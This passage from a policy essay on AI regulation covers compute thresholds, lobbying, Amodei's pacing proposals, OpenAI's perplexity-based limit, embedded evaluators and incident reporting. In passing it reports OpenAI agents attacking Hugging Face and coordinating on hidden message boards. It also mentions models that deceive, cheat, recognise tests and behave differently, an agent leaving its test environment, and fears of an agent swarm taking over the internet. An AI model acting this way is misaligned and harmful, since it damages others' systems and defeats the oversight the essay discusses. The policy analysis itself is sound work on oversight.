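Even a government with full access to a company's records needs people who can interpret them. Bengio and colleagues report that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that it is also becoming harder to understand why models do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

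The best public account of the Hugging Face attack came from three researchers at two nonprofits, not from a government agency. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work but needed the company's cooperation, and OpenAI redacted many details about the main model involved, according to Hawley. An agency with equally skilled staff and the power to demand documents might have established what OpenAI knew and when.

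The Medicare breach is weaker evidence of a skills shortage, because the delays were mostly in passing on the news. Services Australia's security staff began checking OpenAI's email on a Monday and confirmed the weakness by Tuesday. But the email had sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only after someone in the minister's office asked whether Services Australia had contacted the institute.

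A government can hire experts and still lack the power to act on what they find. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has skilled staff but no legal power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Rules tied to numbers that age

A law needs a way to decide which models it covers, and a number is easy to check. But the meaning of a number such as 10²⁵ FLOP changes as developers learn to do more with the same computation. If efficiency triples every year, the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability after t years is

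C(t) = 10²⁵ / 3^t

This falls to a tenth of the original figure when 3^t = 10, after about 2.1 years. The growth rate is uncertain. Using the range of estimates given earlier, a tenfold fall takes 3.9 years if the rate is 1.8 times a year and 1.4 years if it is 5.3.

EU negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023. If efficiency tripled each year, then by early 2026 a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match the abilities they had in mind. By August 2026, when the EU could first fine a developer, about 5 × 10²³ FLOP would have been enough.

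The same threshold can also cover too many models. If the compute used to train leading models grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, it rises tenfold in about a year and a half, and a threshold that once covered only a few exceptional models starts to cover ordinary ones. The threshold also counts only training compute, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers increasingly improve results by using more compute when a model answers.

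Thresholds are still useful as a first filter, and they do less harm when officials can adjust them or make exceptions, as the European Commission can.

OpenAI wants the US to base its rules on capability instead. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation that can evolve as the technology does", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Such rules would address dangerous abilities more directly, but capability tests also go out of date, as several coding benchmarks and METR's tasks have. A law tied to a particular test might go out of date sooner than one tied to a number of computing operations.

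### Competition between companies and countries

A company that delays a model for extra tests bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. It may also lose market share to less careful competitors. AP reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. This is one person's opinion, but he had worked at both companies.

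Governments have the same worry about foreign rivals. In WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because the US would "lose our edge to China", and said companies that wanted to slow down should do so themselves. That advice overlooks the risk that a company slowing down alone could fall behind its competitors.

If Amodei is right that American companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead by stopping for six weeks while the Chinese companies carried on. A rule that added a few days of testing would reduce the lead far less, so the risk of losing it is a much stronger argument against a long moratorium than against most of the laws now in force.

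Competition does not always prevent caution, either. Anthropic postponed a pretraining run despite having rivals, and the EU and China have both regulated AI even though their developers trail American ones.

### Lobbying

The benefits of a new technology tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people and companies, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across society. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats this difference as a major reason law struggles with innovation. The difference also gives companies a strong reason to pay lobbyists, while few of the people who might be harmed have much reason to organise.

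Lobbying can influence how officials interpret uncertain evidence. The ecologists Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters argued that when scientists are unsure how many fish a population can lose, political pressure favours the more optimistic estimates, and fleets catch too many. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn of something similar in AI. Calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay regulation and protect industry in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

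AI companies lobby over regulation. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* describes a lobbying battle that lasted several years before California passed SB 53, and attributes the lack of federal rules to technology money. Days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, according to Perrigo. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not.

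None of this proves that lobbying decided the outcome. The New Republic's article is openly opinionated, and a company can profit from a policy that is also right. Many of those who signed the letter also joined an alliance to build open-source tools against cyberattacks, which could help defenders. The industry also loses sometimes, as when the Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws.

OpenAI's call for mandatory rules could reflect real concern, a hope that one national law will replace stricter state laws, or both. Its position on specific bills will be better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation.

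### Real disagreement about the risk

Lawmakers who have the same information and no contact with lobbyists can still disagree. Suppose a rule would avoid a loss of L if a danger is real, and would cost C for nothing if it isn't. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the rule is worth having when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (L + C)

Suppose a rule would avoid $95 billion of damage if the danger is real and waste $5 billion if it isn't. The rule is worth adopting if the probability of the danger is above 5%. An official who puts that probability at 10% should therefore support the rule, while one who puts it at 2% should oppose it, and the available evidence may not show who is right. Waiting for more research makes sense only if the research is likely to change the decision before the harm occurs.

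Estimates of the largest risks differ widely. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, argues that states should not be able to enforce laws based on the smallest possibility of an existential disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats expert disagreement as a sign of fundamental uncertainty about where AI is heading.

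The dispute does not simply follow party lines. Steve Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have called for restrictions on AI, as WYSO reported. Lawmakers in both parties agree that the technology industry needs more safeguards, yet even narrow bills have failed. Some of the remaining arguments are about who should make the rules. Congress has spent much of its effort on whether federal law should override state law, which better evidence about AI's risks would not settle.

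Casper and colleagues argue that uncertainty is a reason for some regulation. Low-cost rules that help people identify and study risks can be worthwhile for both the official who says 2% and the one who says 10%.

### The case for waiting

Some people think the delay is smaller than it looks because existing law already applies to AI. Victims can sue for negligence or breach of contract, and criminal law still covers fraud. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT, is suing OpenAI, which says he misused the product. Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach violated existing laws.

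Existing law works best when a familiar kind of harm has a clear cause. It is harder to apply to AI agents because several companies may share responsibility and the harm may be unintended. Many computer-crime laws, for example, depend on what a person meant to do.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) also object to relying on laws written for other purposes. They compare it to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. President Biden's reporting order fits this description. It relied on a Cold War defence law and was quick to issue but easy to repeal.

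Passing a law early can lock in the wrong target. Delay improved the EU's AI Act, because the law would have had no duties for general-purpose models if the EU had passed it within a year of proposing it.

Early rules can also protect companies that are already large. If complying with a law costs $2 million a year, a company with $10 million in sales would spend 20% of its revenue on compliance, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.01%. The revenue test in California's SB 53 avoids most of this problem.

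Frazier objects that strict laws prevent the experiments from which developers learn to make AI safer. He recommends tolerating small, varied errors and learning from them. This is sensible for a faulty chatbot feature that a company can switch off, but less convincing for agents that get into other organisations' computers, whose owners never agreed to take part in the experiments.

Some delay also comes from safeguards worth keeping. Public comment lets people point out mistakes in a draft rule, and courts can stop an agency from exceeding its powers. A government that skipped both could act faster, but bad rules could also take effect sooner.

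The acceptable delay depends on whether people can undo the harm. Regulators could clean up car exhaust decades late because the air recovers. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a rule passed after release can't prevent misuse as an earlier one could have.

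## Proposals to slow development or speed up oversight

How far AI gets ahead of the law depends on how quickly AI improves and how long officials take to respond. In the earlier example, AI's time horizon doubled every 4 months, so it grew 64-fold in the 24 months before a law took effect. If the horizon doubled every 8 months instead, it would grow 8-fold. It would also grow 8-fold if AI kept improving at today's pace but the law took effect in 12 months. AI companies have proposed versions of both remedies, and call slower development "pacing".

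### The employees' statement and Amodei's first essay

Employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and 1,386 of them have signed it, including Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that progress might outrun people's ability to control AI, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

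Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them.
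2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

The second step has a legal problem, because competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law. Amodei therefore suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

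Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so an extra year or two would be useful. He would use it for better monitoring and containment, alignment (making models behave as intended), research into how models work internally, and testing.

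A slowdown would also postpone benefits. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Pacing applies to new frontier models, so doctors and scientists could keep using existing ones, which most organisations have barely begun to exploit. But if the next model would have found a treatment, some patients would still die waiting for it. That delay is hard to justify unless companies use the extra time well.

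### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles:

- **Risk assessment:** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
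- **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier company would give outside experts access similar to an employee's.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** A much more capable model could not help build later frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
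- **Pacing:** A regulator would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds.

States could set stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, immediately objected to the power to block a model. He argued that Amodei had written at length about making AI behave but nothing about making regulators behave, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is a fair criticism of the outline, because an official who can stop a training run could use that power to help a political ally's company. Governments already give aviation and drug regulators similar powers, and limit them with published criteria, written reasons and appeals to a court. An AI law would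 need the same limits, and a short deadline for decisions, since a wrongly blocked company could lose its market position within weeks.

Le Pogam also argued that such rules favour incumbents, which can afford the lawyers and will help write the rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted a similar accusation in June, when Amodei called for mandatory testing. One reply is that the law would exempt smaller companies. Another, from Saanya Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, is that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. That is some evidence of sincerity, but a sincere proposal can still protect incumbents. A start-up would become subject to the law just as it caught up with the incumbents, so the cost of testing and the speed of the regulator's decisions would matter a great deal.

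### What a waiting period would do

The wait is meant to interrupt the research feedback described earlier, so that people can study a new model before it helps build the next one. If training a model takes 90 days and can't start until its predecessor is allowed to help, each generation lengthens by the full wait.

| Waiting period | Time per generation | Most generations per year if training were instant |
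|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | No limit |
| 14 days | 104 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 150 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 180 days | 4 |

On these assumptions, a 90-day wait halves the pace. The real slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models would continue the research during the wait. The last column matters more if AI makes training much faster, because the wait would still limit how often a new model could help develop its successor.

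A company could evade the wording by building a series of modestly better models and claiming that none was "much more capable" than the last. The exemption for safety work is also hard to police. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as safety research but became a standard way to make chatbots more useful.

If Chinese companies did not also pause, a full 90-day halt would use up a quarter to a half of the 6-to-12-month lead that Amodei claims for American companies, and the next generation of models would require another halt. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on chips and on China's remote use of data centres. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does and can absorb reasonable precautions. Both assume that the controls work. An agreement with China would be safer, but each side would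 need a way to detect secret training.

Other critics find the proposals far too weak. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called this so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He supposed that six more generations might take AI to a critical level of capability; six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks. Häggström wants companies to stop. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence.

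Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. His first reason would not apply to a pause that China joined and both sides could verify. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support such a pause, and found no explanation of why he is confident that AI can be built safely.

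### OpenAI's proposed limit

On the day Amodei's second essay was published, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits differ from Amodei's thresholds, which a company could pass once its safety measures had caught up. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI also wants such thresholds, but argues that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it became too capable.

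OpenAI would let the limits rise over time. For the first threshold, it would focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The most important detail is how to measure the distance between AI and people, for which OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests.

### Perplexity as a speedometer

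Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It comes from the error used in pretraining, averaged over n tokens:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n  and  perplexity = e^L

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first correct token, and so on. L is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured L on company code that it had kept out of training, and found about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for those later models. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model's average uncertainty was equal to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

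In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published these normally secret figures and asked other developers to adopt the measure. He wants them to agree on a limit that none would cross until they could monitor AI well enough, and he warned that AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, as Mint's *Explained* reported. He has not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

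Comparing companies is difficult, first because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a file of code the same overall probability, with a total error of 1,000. If one model splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. If the other uses 800 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.25, even though both models predict the file equally well. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this.

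Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code better than an equally capable one trained on more biology, and OpenAI's models may predict OpenAI's code better because they were trained on more code in that style. If OpenAI published the test code, companies could train on it. A neutral organisation could keep a varied set of texts secret and test every company's model on them, but it would need access to each model as it was after pretraining, which companies rarely provide.

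Perplexity also does not measure what models learn in reinforcement learning. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the 50% time horizon METR measured grew about 60-fold. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that growth.

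Perplexity also does not show how far a model's abilities exceed people's. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models, which are not superintelligent, predict the next token better than people do. Perplexity alone would therefore be a poor basis for a legal limit, but it is a promising way to follow one company's pretraining, and METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed it as a natural measure to track.

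### What the companies have done so far

In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, and said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic has taken several steps, which Amodei describes as experiments instead of permanent commitments:

- It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay. Amodei says no incident prompted it.
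- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and plans to move more than 100 others.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, by its own count.
- It put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker.

Outsiders can easily check only the last of these. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would have been ready to start training in November. The company's stock market listing helps a little, because US law punishes companies that mislead investors about important facts. Customers could not have noticed OpenAI's pause from its releases. GPT-6.2 came out in November, perhaps because OpenAI had largely finished it before the pause.

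Voluntary restraint also depends on what competitors do. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that information.

### Evaluators and auditors

An embedded evaluator works inside a company over a long period, so oversight does not have to wait for a finished model or a formal request for documents. Under Amodei's September plan, evaluators would have access to offices, computer systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research used such access at OpenAI to trace the agents' message boards back to May in six days.

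Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. But according to Zvi, companies have not yet given them full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect intellectual property. METR also had to accept heavy redactions in its report on Anthropic.

The model for this is banking, where government supervisors work inside some large banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, but they still sometimes act too late. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 although Federal Reserve staff had found serious weaknesses there, and the Fed's own review concluded that they had not acted firmly enough. An evaluator who finds a danger needs to be able to report it to someone with the power and the will to act.

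Licensed auditors could check AI companies against a written standard, and an authority could withdraw their licences for poor work. Europe uses this system for medical devices. Private organisations approved by national governments inspect manufacturers before their riskier products go on sale, which gives the state more inspectors than it could hire itself. But the manufacturer pays the inspector and may hide evidence. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality controls of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. AI auditors would need the right to make surprise checks, and they would be more independent if a regulator chose them and companies paid for them through a common fund.

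Zvi doubts that risk reports will reveal much if a company wants to game them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own decisions. The White House Accord also includes a commitment to outside auditors, but it is not legally binding.

### Faster reports of incidents

The EU and California already require some incident reports, and New York will from January. If a law with a 72-hour deadline like New York's had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to tell the Australian government at least 26 days sooner than it did.

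A reporting deadline works only for incidents that people recognise and are willing to report. American aviation has had a separate system for less serious cases since 1976, in which pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and looks for patterns. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. A similar system for AI could collect cases that may fall outside SB 53, such as an agent leaving its test environment without doing damage. It would have to exclude deliberate violations, or companies could escape punishment by reporting them.

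### Duties that follow test results

A compute threshold tells a company before training whether a law will apply. A capability trigger depends on what the finished model can do. The two can work together:

1. A model above a certain level of training compute has to take a set of official tests.
2. If it passes a danger threshold, such as breaking into a simulated company network, stricter duties begin.
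3. The regulator replaces the tests as they go out of date, without a new law.

The federal government's voluntary review of AI models' hacking ability already works partly this way, because a test result determines which models qualify. The European Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below the EU's compute threshold if the model is capable enough.

Capability triggers need more careful testing than compute thresholds do. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a test of 20 attempts has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of missing the ability. Better tools might also improve the model's results after release, and some models may recognise a test and behave differently. Regulators would therefore have to run many attempts, use strong harnesses and repeat the tests after major updates.

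### Rules with an expiry date

Lawmakers can also write a review date into a rule. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the Commission to reconsider the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 8-fold between annual reviews. If reviews were four years apart, they would grow about 4,000-fold between reviews, if the trend lasted that long.

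A review clause leaves the old rule in force if lawmakers do nothing. A sunset clause ends the rule unless they renew it, which puts more pressure on them but can remove a useful protection by accident. In March 2020 three American surveillance powers lapsed because Congress could not agree on how to renew them. For AI, it is probably safer to let an agency update technical details such as tests and thresholds every year, and to use sunset clauses for exceptional powers like the power to stop a training run.
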